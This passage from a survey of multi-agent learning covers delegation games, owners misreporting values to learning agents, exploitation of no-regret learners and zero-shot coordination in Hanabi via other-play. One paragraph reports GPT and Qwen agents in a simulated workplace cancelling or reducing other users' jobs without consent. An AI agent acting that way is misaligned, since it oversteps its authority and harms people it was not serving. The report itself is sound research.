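| | Adaptive agent | Unyielding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agent | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 7 |
| Unyielding agent | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both owners deploy unyielding agents, the agents crash in every round. An owner who then retrains its agent to yield gets 2 instead of 0, but the other owner gets 7, so each has a reason to wait for the other to give in. If the owners randomize, each deploys an unyielding agent with probability 5/9 in equilibrium and expects about 3.1, less than the 4.5 each would get if both deployed adaptive agents.

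An owner can also gain an advantage by making its agent learn more slowly than the other, which works as a partial commitment. If both agents start by yielding half the time, yielding is at first the better action for each. The faster learner is the first to yield more than two thirds of the time, and from then on the slower one does better by driving on.

Learning settings also matter in other games. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) examined designers who choose the settings of agents that pick routes through a network. A designer's best response was a low learning rate or exploration rate when the population had a high one, and a high rate when the population had a low one. In simulated pricing, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found that faster learning by some types of agent tended to benefit their opponents more. Exploration rules can also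 favour one player, as in Wang and Wu's example with payoffs of (5, 2) and (3, 3).

### Different ideas of a fair outcome

Owners can also end up with nothing when neither is trying to exploit the other. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied owners who train their agents separately, each aiming for an outcome that it considers fair. One of their games is an uneven version of the battle of the sexes, which they call Bach or Stravinsky:

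| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the payoffs at the two equilibria were (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players could toss a shared coin and get 2.5 each on average, which would be acceptable under any standard that treats both players alike. In the uneven game, reasonable standards favour different outcomes. (B, B) has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, but (S, S) gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. A coin toss between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two payoffs. If one owner trains its agent for the highest total and the other for the best minimum, the agents choose B and S and get 0.

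Stastny and colleagues trained agents with LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described above, and with a generalised form of tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat agent learns two policies. One maximises a chosen welfare function, which scores outcomes by combining both players' payoffs, and the other punishes defection. Both kinds of agent played four games: the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game, a repeated version of the game above, and a new coin game in which the outcome with the highest total payoff favours one player. In the new coin game, some coins pay out only if both players collect them together, but each player can also collect coins of its own colour by itself. Under a welfare function that rewards equality, the less favoured player can take some of its own coins without being punished.

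In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated. In the two games with competing ideas of fairness, they did somewhat worse than agents that had trained together, even when both pursued the same welfare function. When they pursued different ones, cooperation fell sharply. In the new coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes made matters worse by punishing the other agent's attempt at a fair outcome as defection. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but different runs settled on different equilibria, which caused the same failures.

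The proposed remedy is a norm-adaptive agent, which accepts several welfare functions instead of one. If its partner seems to follow a different function, the agent draws again at random from the set it accepts, and it punishes only behaviour that it still classes as defection. In experiments on the uneven Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no welfare function in common.

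This flexibility can also be exploited. Suppose that each owner decides whether its agent will accept both equilibria or only the one that the owner prefers. Ignoring the rounds lost before the agents agree, the average payoffs are:

| | Accepts both | Accepts only S |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Accepts only B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each owner gains by being inflexible if the other is flexible, but both get nothing if both are inflexible, so the owners are again playing a game of chicken. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a basic trade-off between robust cooperation and protection against exploitation. Their method also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, which owners may have reason to conceal.

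### A game between owners

An owner may not control its agent's policy directly. For example, an advertiser might tell a bidding program what a customer is worth and let the program bid. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked whether such owners should tell their agents the truth. In their model, each owner reports a number, such as a production cost, to its agent. The agents then play repeatedly as if the reports were true, but the owners' payoffs depend on the true numbers.

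The agents are regret-minimising. An agent's regret is what it would have earned by always playing the single action that turned out best, minus what it actually earned. If an agent earned 150 over 100 rounds and its best fixed action would have earned 180, its regret is 30, or 0.3 per round. A regret-minimising (or no-regret) agent's average regret per round approaches zero as the game goes on. One common method, multiplicative weights, gives higher probability to actions that would have earned more so far.

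The hindsight comparison holds the other players' actions fixed. A regret-minimising agent therefore adapts well to what the others do but ignores how its own behaviour changes what they do. An owner who understands this influence can exploit it with a false report.

Kolumbus and Nisan restrict their analysis to games in which all regret-minimising agents must approach the same average outcome. Their theory needs this restriction. They prove that in any game with more than one coarse correlated equilibrium, some regret-minimising rules never settle, even on average. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to a single fixed action. Chicken has more than one, so knowing that both agents minimise regret is not enough to predict who yields.

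### When misreporting hurts both owners

One of their examples is Cournot competition, the quantity-setting game described earlier. The market price is 1 − (q₁ + q₂), and each unit truly costs 1/2 to produce. If firm 1's owner reports a cost of x₁, its agent's best response is to produce (1 − x₁ − q₂)/2. Combining this with the same formula for firm 2 gives the quantities that the agents approach:

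q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3

q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3.

The owners' profits depend on the true cost of 1/2. If both tell the truth, each firm produces 1/6, the price is 2/3, and each earns 1/6 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/36. Given the rival's report, the most profitable report for firm 1 is (2 − x₂)/4. This is 3/8 if the rival tells the truth and 2/5 if the rival reports 2/5:

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
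|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

In the second row, firm 1's agent acts as if production costs less than it does, so it produces more than it otherwise would. The extra output lowers the price, but firm 2's agent responds by cutting its own output, which more than makes up for firm 1's loss. Firm 1 ends up producing exactly what it would choose if it could commit to a quantity before firm 2 moved.

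The third row is the equilibrium between the owners. Both earn less than they would by reporting their true costs, but an owner who alone went back to reporting truthfully would earn only about 1/56. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, and buyers benefit because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5. If both owners instead overstated their costs as 5/8, they would together produce the monopoly quantity and earn 1/32 each, but either could then gain by reporting a lower cost.

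Kolumbus and Nisan prove that misreporting never raises either firm's profit in this kind of market if both firms still produce at the owners' equilibrium. If their costs differ, however, one firm may push the other out of the market. Suppose the true costs are 0.3 and 0.6. By reporting 0.2, the lower-cost firm gets its agent to produce 0.4, which lowers the price to 0.6, so its rival cannot profit by producing. The lower-cost firm's profit rises from about 0.111 to 0.12.

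### When misreporting helps both owners, or neither

A false report can also make both owners better off. The following game has the structure of an example by Kolumbus and Nisan:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is better for the row player whatever the column player does, and the column player's best response to Bottom is Left. Truthful agents therefore reach (2, 2). Both owners would prefer (3, 4), but the row agent keeps choosing Bottom.

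Suppose the row owner tells its agent that the payoff for (Top, Left) is 5 instead of 1. The reported game has a single equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. The row agent plays Top half the time, which makes the column agent indifferent between its actions. The column agent plays Left a quarter of the time, which makes the row agent indifferent, since Top then appears to pay 5/4 + 9/4 = 3.5 and Bottom pays 2/4 + 12/4 = 3.5. The row owner's true average payoff is

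(1 + 3 × 3 + 2 + 3 × 4)/8 = 3,

because each outcome in the left column occurs an eighth of the time and each in the right column three eighths. The same calculation for the column owner gives (3 + 3 × 4 + 2 + 3 × 1)/8 = 2.5. One owner's lie has thus raised both payoffs from 2.

If the row owner exaggerates more, the column agent plays Left even less often and the row owner's payoff moves towards 3.5. The column owner can then gain by reporting a payoff slightly below 4 for (Top, Left), where its true payoff is 3. This makes the row agent play Top nearly always, and the row owner's payoff approaches 3 while the column owner's approaches 4. The row owner loses some of its gain, but both owners still do much better than with truthful reports.

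In opposing-interests games, Kolumbus and Nisan found that misreporting makes no difference in the end. These are two-action games in which one player wants the actions to match, the other wants them to differ, and the only equilibrium is random:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

Suppose the row owner can misreport its payoff of 2 and the column owner its payoff of 3. At the equilibrium, each agent plays its actions with the probabilities that make the other agent indifferent, so each owner's report determines how the other owner's agent plays.

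| Row owner reports | Column owner reports | Row owner's payoff | Column owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 3 (true) | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

Each owner can gain by lying while the other tells the truth, and both gain if both report 1. But that arrangement isn't stable, because the row owner could raise its payoff from 1/4 to 1/3 by reporting 0. The last row of the table is the owners' equilibrium, where both get the same payoffs as if they had told the truth. The paper proves that the owners' equilibrium always gives the truthful payoffs in two-action games of this type.

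Bidding through a learning agent can also reverse the usual incentives to be truthful in an auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so people who bid for themselves do best by bidding their true value. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that owners of regret-minimising agents have a reason to misreport their value to the agent in second-price auctions but prefer to tell the truth in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bid.

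### Moving between equilibria and changing the game

An unyielding agent in chicken leads the pair to an outcome that was already an equilibrium. Once the agent's partner has learned to yield, the owner can let the agent learn from the true payoffs again. The agent will keep driving on because that gives it 7, while yielding would give it 6.

In the Cournot example, the false report makes the agents learn a different game. The quantities 1/4 and 1/8 are not an equilibrium at the true costs, because firm 1's best response to 1/8 is 3/16. If its agent started learning from the true cost, it would cut production, and both firms would move back to 1/6. The owner therefore has to maintain the false report as long as the agents keep learning.

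A false report can also move the agents from one existing equilibrium to another. If an owner in chicken reports a payoff of 3 for a crash instead of 0, driving on becomes its agent's better action whatever its partner does. The partner learns to yield, and the outcome remains stable after the owner corrects the report. A rule requiring agents to learn from true payoffs could therefore undo the manipulation in the Cournot market but might come too late in chicken.

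Delegating decisions to agents doesn't always create new outcomes. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) models a game between language models that advise large groups of people. For the version played once, it proves that under certain conditions the equilibria between the models produce exactly the same overall outcomes as the equilibria of the original game.

### Exploiting a learner over time

Other researchers study a player who chooses every action itself and plans ahead against a learning agent. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) distinguishes this one-sided problem from games between owners, in which everyone acts strategically. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to one strategy, possibly a randomized one, when the other player responds in its own best interest. This value is 7 in the chicken game above.

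A no-regret learner that faces the same action in every round must converge to a best response, as *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) explains. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that a planner can therefore earn nearly the Stackelberg value per round against any such learner. The planner cannot earn more than that if the two players' payoffs always sum to a constant.

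In other games, a planner can sometimes earn more by changing its behaviour over time. Suppose the planner chooses the row and the learner the column:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| B | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants the outcome (B, Right), but a learner that expects B will choose Middle. No fixed strategy earns the planner more than 0. Now suppose that the planner plays A for 1,000 rounds and then B for 1,000 rounds, and that the learner, roughly like multiplicative weights, favours the action that would have earned the most so far:

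1. During the first 1,000 rounds the learner plays Left. By the end, Left has a total of 100, Right has 0 and Middle has −1,000.
2. After the switch to B, the total for Left falls by 1 per round and drops to 0 after 100 rounds.
3. For the remaining 900 rounds the learner plays Right, because the total for Middle is still negative. The planner earns 2 in each of these rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole game.

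The learner earns 0 in total, as it would have by always playing Right or always playing Middle, so it has no regret. It was exploited because the first phase still influenced its choices more than the second did. M-FOS's extortion of naive learners also depended on their slow reactions. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes an earlier result in which an auctioneer can design a changing auction to take the entire gain of a bidder that uses a standard no-regret rule.

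### Learning rules that resist exploitation

A stricter measure, swap regret, detects the learner's mistake in this example. Swap regret is how much more the learner could have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner 1 more in each of 900 rounds, so its swap regret is 900. A no-swap-regret rule is a learning rule whose average swap regret approaches zero. Deng and colleagues showed that against such a rule, a planner can do essentially no better than play the same strategy throughout.

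Arunachaleswaran and colleagues add that no other learning rule does at least as well as a no-swap-regret rule against every possible planner and clearly better against some. For multiplicative weights and similar rules, such a better rule does exist in some games. Still, in some contract settings, both sides earn more when the learner uses a rule that the planner can manipulate.

These rules also don't protect a learner against commitment. A no-swap-regret learner facing a driver who never yields will learn to yield, since any other response would leave it worse off. The rule limits the planner to its Stackelberg value, but in chicken that is the planner's highest possible payoff.

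The protection can also be slow to take effect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the planner's payoff may approach the Stackelberg value very slowly, and that games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) gives a limit on how much a planner can gain in the meantime. The limit depends on how far the outcomes available to the planner are from those a no-swap-regret rule would allow.

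With several learners, equilibrium selection becomes a problem again, because the learners also play a game among themselves. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) constructs a game in which a planner facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value. The planner can commit to a strategy but cannot choose how the learners then coordinate.

Several learners can also be easier to exploit than one. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers whose algorithms trade on a marketplace while its owner tries to take as much of their profit as possible. They show that the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time, even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret rule. They also construct a set of rules that prevents this when all the sellers follow them. The sellers need to know one another's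 payoffs but not the marketplace owner's.

These rules require the sellers to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that any efficient rules with the same guarantees would also provide an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria in general, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Sellers who could share secret random numbers could avoid the problem by acting as a single learner, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

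### Giving each user a separate agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested language-model agents in simulated workplaces where users compete for shared resources. They compared a team in which every user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. The agents in the team could usually exchange messages. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers needed to get code changes into a release before a deadline, and patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The results for two Claude models, as a share of the best possible score, were:

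| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator fulfilled one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

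Most of the gap seems to have come from poor coordination rather than from agents tilting the outcome towards their own users. When the teams sharing a budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, agents often completed the order before they had read the relevant message. The closest thing to direct conflict was that GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without their consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, so the interference doesn't explain why the teams did worse.

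Simple changes closed much of the gap. Teams sharing a budget did better with an extra agent that directed the others. In the clinic, more precise instructions raised the success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than their coordinators' rates. When Paliskara and colleagues reran group bookings that had failed with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded without any change and 73.1% succeeded when the software made agents read their messages before ordering.

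A coordinator would still depend on what each user says about the importance of their own jobs, so users would still have an incentive to misreport. The researchers wrote the users' requests in these scenarios, so the results don't show whether real users would exaggerate.

### Evidence beyond theory and simulation

The evidence for manipulation through one's own agent comes mainly from proofs and simulations. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated the agents and calculated what rational owners would report, but did not observe real owners. Stastny and colleagues used small games, and Paliskara and colleagues used commercial language models with simulated users.

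Real markets meet some of the conditions, since advertisers already give their valuations to automated bidding agents. But to profit from a false report, an owner would also need to know roughly how its rivals' agents learn and wait long enough for them to adapt. Such manipulation would be hard to detect from market data alone. A firm that tells its agent that its costs are 3/8 produces the same amount as an honest firm whose costs are 3/8, so an investigator would need to compare the firm's true costs with those it gave its agent.

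## Hanabi: arbitrary conventions and the other-play method

Agents can fail to coordinate even when their owners want the same outcome. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players share a single score. Self-play agents score close to the maximum with the partners they trained with, but agents from separate training runs often score only a few points together because they learned different meanings for the game's hints.

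### The rules of Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Every card they add scores a point, so the maximum is 25. The deck has 50 cards, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own.

As *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) sets out, a player does one of three things on each turn:

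- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in another player's hand, for example "these two cards are blue". This uses up one of eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card. This recovers a token, but may throw away a card that the group needed.
- Play a card. If it is the next card in its stack, it scores a point. If not, the group loses the card and one of its three lives, and the game ends when no lives are left.

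### How a hint acquires a private meaning

Hints are scarce, so good players make each one convey more than its literal content. In a two-player game each player holds five cards, and there are ten possible hints, one for each of the five colours and five numbers. There are also ten simple instructions a player might want to send, since each of the partner's five cards can be played or discarded. Two agents could use the hints as a code for these instructions, limited only by the rule that a hint must match at least one card.

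Suppose that early in training, one agent happens to hint blue slightly more often when its partner's first card is useless. The partner then does slightly better by discarding its first card after a blue hint. Once it does so regularly, the first agent has a reason to hint blue exactly when that card is useless, and the meaning becomes fixed. With a different random seed, the same process could start with red. Both conventions work equally well because the rules treat all colours alike. If the five colour hints carry five different meanings, there are 120 equally good ways to assign them, and two runs that each settle on one at random have a 1 in 120 chance of matching.

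*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports arbitrary conventions in trained Hanabi agents. In one case, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". A mistake like this can lose the group a life and a card it needs.

Hu and colleagues therefore measured not only self-play but also cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. They aimed for zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with an independently trained partner at the first meeting, with no time to adapt.

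### The lever game

Hu and colleagues introduce their solution with a simpler game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, each gets 1, and otherwise they get nothing. They can do no better than choose at random, which gives an expected payoff of 0.1.

Now suppose that one of the ten levers gives a score of only 0.9, while the other nine give 1. Two agents trained together to maximise their joint score will settle on one of those nine. But nothing distinguishes the nine from one another, so two agents from separate runs choose the same one with probability 1/9 and expect a score of only about 0.11. If both pulled the 0.9 lever, which is unique, they would get 0.9 every time.

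Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds this solution by training each agent for a partner that may have labelled the nine equal levers differently. Suppose both agents pull the 0.9 lever with probability p. When they pull one of the others, the random labels make each of the nine equally likely, so their expected payoff is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

The expected payoff under other-play is 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1, where p is the probability of choosing the 0.9 lever. Because p = 0 is a local maximum, a learner that makes only small improvements could in principle get stuck there. In the experiment, with results averaged over 30 seeds, other-play agents learned to choose the 0.9 lever and did so both in training and with new partners. Self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed to coordinate with new partners.

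### Symmetries and the two objectives

A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's states, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Formally, a relabelling φ pairs every state, observation and action with exactly one other, or with itself. It is a symmetry if it satisfies three conditions:

- The probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a equals the probability of moving from φ(s) to φ(s′) after φ(a).
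- The reward for a step equals the reward for the relabelled step.
- The probability of each observation equals the probability of the relabelled observation in the relabelled situation.

In Hanabi, any rearrangement of the five colours is a symmetry, such as swapping red and blue everywhere, but swapping 1s and 5s is not, because players must build each stack upwards from 1. In the lever game, any rearrangement of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but a rearrangement that moves the 0.9 lever is not.

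A symmetry also transforms policies. If the policy π hints blue to mean "discard your first card", and φ swaps red and blue, then φ(π) hints red to mean the same thing. In general, φ(π) takes action φ(a) after history φ(τ) with the same probability that π takes action a after history τ.

Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the first player uses π₁ and the second uses π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

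J(π₁, π₂).

Other-play instead maximises

J_OP(π₁, π₂) = the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

Self-play thus rewards a policy for working with one particular partner, and other-play rewards it for working with every relabelled version of that partner.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a second small game, taken from earlier work, that shows how this affects communication. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off as a signal to Bob, give up 3 points to let him see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess for 1 point. In self-play, the agents learn that "on" means cat, or that "on" means dog, and score 10. If Alice and Bob come from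 runs with opposite conventions, they score −10. Under other-play, each convention therefore has an average score of 0. Showing the animal scores 7 with any sensible partner because it needs no agreed convention, so other-play selects it, even though a shared convention would score more.

### Why every designer should use it, and the hidden assumption

Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule a group of designers should all adopt if they must train their agents separately. The designers can agree on the rule but have no shared labels for the game's actions and states.

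1. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, since the game is the same under new names. So J(π₁, π₂) = J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) for every symmetry φ.
2. Combining one fixed symmetry with each symmetry in the full set gives the full set again, in a different order. If φ₂ is equally likely to be any symmetry, then so is φ₁ followed by φ₂ or φ₂ followed by φ₁, whatever φ₁ is.
3. Together these facts allow the other-play objective to be rewritten, where E denotes an average over all symmetries:

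E J(π₁, φ₂(π₂)) = E J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁(φ₂(π₂))) = E J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)).

The left-hand equality uses step 1 and the right-hand one uses step 2. The last expression is the average score of two agents whose labels vary independently. Two designers without shared labels are in the same situation, because their learning rule cannot distinguish π from φ(π) and so must produce every relabelled version with equal probability. The other-play objective therefore equals the score the designers can expect when their agents meet, and the policy that maximises it gives them the best expected score they can reach with a shared rule.

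No designer gains by switching to a different rule either. If one did, that designer's new policy and the other designer's old policy would together have a higher other-play score than the maximum, which is impossible. Other-play is therefore an equilibrium in the choice of learning rules, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it is the best one.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that this argument tacitly assumes the other-play objective has a single best solution. If incompatible policies tie for the highest score, designers who all use other-play may still end up with different ones, as happens in the two-stage lever game. They also note that the argument relies on an informal idea of what it means to have no shared labels.

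The assumption about labels also limits where the method applies. People who lose each other in a city may both go to a famous landmark, although nothing in the abstract structure of the problem favours it. Other-play is designed to ignore such shared associations, so it suits partners who have only the rules of the game in common.

### Training with separate relabellings

A large game such as Hanabi has too many policies to calculate the other-play score directly, so Hu and colleagues approximate it by changing what the agents see during training. At the start of each game, the software gives each agent its own random rearrangement of the colours. It then translates every card and hint into that agent's colours, and translates the agent's actions back.

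For example, a blue card might appear red to one agent and green to the other. If the first agent gives a hint it sees as red, its partner sees a green hint that points to the same cards. The next game relabels the colours again, so the agents cannot learn that a red hint means "discard your first card". They can still rely on the number on each card and on which cards a hint points to, because the relabelling changes neither.

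The agents must receive different rearrangements. If both saw the same one, a red hint from one agent would always reach the other as a red hint, and by step 1 of the proof their private code would score as well as before. Other-play changes only how the agents see the game, so a trainer can add it to almost any self-play method but must know the game's symmetries beforehand.

### Results in Hanabi

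Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tested SAD with an auxiliary task, in which the agents learn to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or still unknown. For each of the four resulting methods they trained 12 models, using four neural network designs with three seeds each, and paired every model with every other model of the same method for 10,000 games. The average scores were:

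| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play. SAD agents lost almost nine tenths of their score when they were paired with a partner from another run, while agents trained with both additions lost only about 2 points. Other-play barely lowered the self-play score in Hanabi, whereas in the lever game it lowered the payoff by a tenth.

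The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than other-play alone, although it makes no use of symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on literal facts about their cards. Arbitrary colour codes were therefore not the only reason SAD agents scored poorly in cross-play.

With the simplest network design, other-play agents from different seeds coordinated almost perfectly, but more complex designs led to different strategies and lower cross-play scores. The agent that did best in cross-play tended to use a colour hint to tell its partner to keep a card, or to clarify a number hint that followed. Its worst partner used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play permits both conventions because neither treats one colour differently from another. Treutlein and colleagues therefore suggest that the remaining gap of more than 8 points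 between self-play and cross-play may come from the method itself rather than from imperfect training.

In practice, designers would also write their own software, so a test that varies only the seed might miss the resulting differences. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this in Yokai, another cooperative game. They built 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, trained each with eight seeds, and discarded the 11 versions that played badly even in self-play. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within statistical uncertainty. The result covers only one game and one underlying learning algorithm.

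### A small test with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order, and was told nothing about either bot. To reduce the effect of luck, the two bots played the same decks with different people.

| | Other-play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
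| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games that lost all three lives | 45% | 85% |

The other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three. If neither bot were better, a result this one-sided would be very unlikely (p = 0.004).

Hu and colleagues counted the points that a team had scored before losing its last life, which raised both bots' averages. Other researchers count such games as zero. The test also compared only one bot of each kind. The other-play bot was the best of its group in cross-play and also used the auxiliary task, so other-play may not explain the full difference. A hand-written bot in an earlier study averaged about 15 points with people, roughly the same as the other-play bot.

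### Approaches that did not work

Before settling on other-play, Hu and colleagues tried level-k reasoning, in which the level-1 agent learns the best response to a partner that acts at random, the level-2 agent learns the best response to level 1, and so on. They hoped that starting every run from the same random player would prevent arbitrary conventions. They trained ten levels with three seeds, and the best cross-play score at any level was 6.87. They also tried a variant called cognitive hierarchies, in which each agent learns the best response to a mixture of all lower levels. Its best cross-play score was 2.48. Training it took several days, while SAD and other-play each reached 23 points in self-play in less than 20 hours.

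In the lever game, level-k reasoning that starts from a random player still leads to an arbitrary convention. Against a partner who pulls levers at random, each 1-point lever has an expected payoff of 0.1 and the 0.9 lever has 0.09. The level-1 agent therefore picks one of the nine 1-point levers, and every higher level copies that choice. But Forkel and colleagues count a later version of level-k reasoning among the methods that greatly improved cross-play in Hanabi.

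Training with a pool of partners looked more successful. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents each. Agents scored about 23.5 on average with members of their own population and about 20 with members of the other. But the two populations used colour hints differently, and they scored well together mainly because they rarely gave them. The agents within these populations also had more similar settings than the 12 models in the main experiment, so the scores are not directly comparable.

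### Closing the gap between training runs

Later results show how much other-play depends on the learning algorithm it is added to. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) added it to PPO, using all 120 colour symmetries. Cross-play scores rose only from 4.02 to 8.61, while self-play scores were about 24 both with and without other-play.

They then replaced the colour symmetries with a broader set of transformations, which they call expected return symmetries. These only have to turn policies that score well in self-play into other policies that score equally well, even if they change the rules of the game. To find them, each designer trains several self-play agents, swaps two actions in their policies, and searches for a change in what the agents observe that restores their scores. Other-play with 11 of these learned transformations scored 21.64 in cross-play.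 It therefore protected agents against differences in strategy that rearranging colours could not produce, and the designers did not need to know any symmetries beforehand.

Off-belief learning, which Hu and other colleagues published in 2021, removes private meanings in another way. A level-1 agent learns to interpret past actions as if a random player had chosen them. A random player's blue hint reveals only which cards are blue, so the agent learns to rely on literal information. A level-2 agent interprets actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them, so it can infer somewhat more. Separate runs tend to develop compatible conventions because each level builds on a shared interpretation from the level below. An extension of the method reached 24.30 in two-player cross-play.

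Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary self-play can do slightly better if the trainer changes one setting. They trained agents with PPO and varied the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards an agent for acting randomly. After training, the agents always took the action that they considered most likely. The average scores with a low and a high coefficient were:

| Players | Low: self-play | Low: cross-play | High: self-play | High: cross-play |
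|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low coefficient was 0.01, and the high one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. A researcher who compared only self-play scores would choose the low coefficient every time, although agents trained with it can barely play with agents from other seeds in larger groups. With a different network design, the five-player cross-play score rose to 23.59. These tests combined agents that had the same network design but different seeds, which is easier than mixing designs, as Hu and colleagues did.

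The reward for randomness works because a completely random policy treats all colours alike. When the reward is weak, a policy that favours one arbitrary colour code can still be a resting point of training. Forkel and colleagues prove that when the reward is above some threshold, only one resting point remains, training reaches it from every starting policy, and the resulting policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers policies that store separate action probabilities for every possible history and assumes exact gradients. They withdrew an earlier claim about the noisy gradients of real training after finding a mistake in its proof.

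Unlike other-play, rewarding randomness does not require the trainer to know the symmetries, but it can select a poor outcome. Suppose that showing Bob the animal in the cat and dog game costs 8 instead of 3. Showing it is still the best choice for strangers, with a payoff of 2 compared with 1 for ending the game. But if Bob always guesses, showing him the animal is worthwhile only if he is right more than 95% of the time, compared with 70% when the cost is 3. A reward for randomness strong enough to prevent private signals also makes Bob too unreliable, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents were too random to learn to play well.

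### Playing with people

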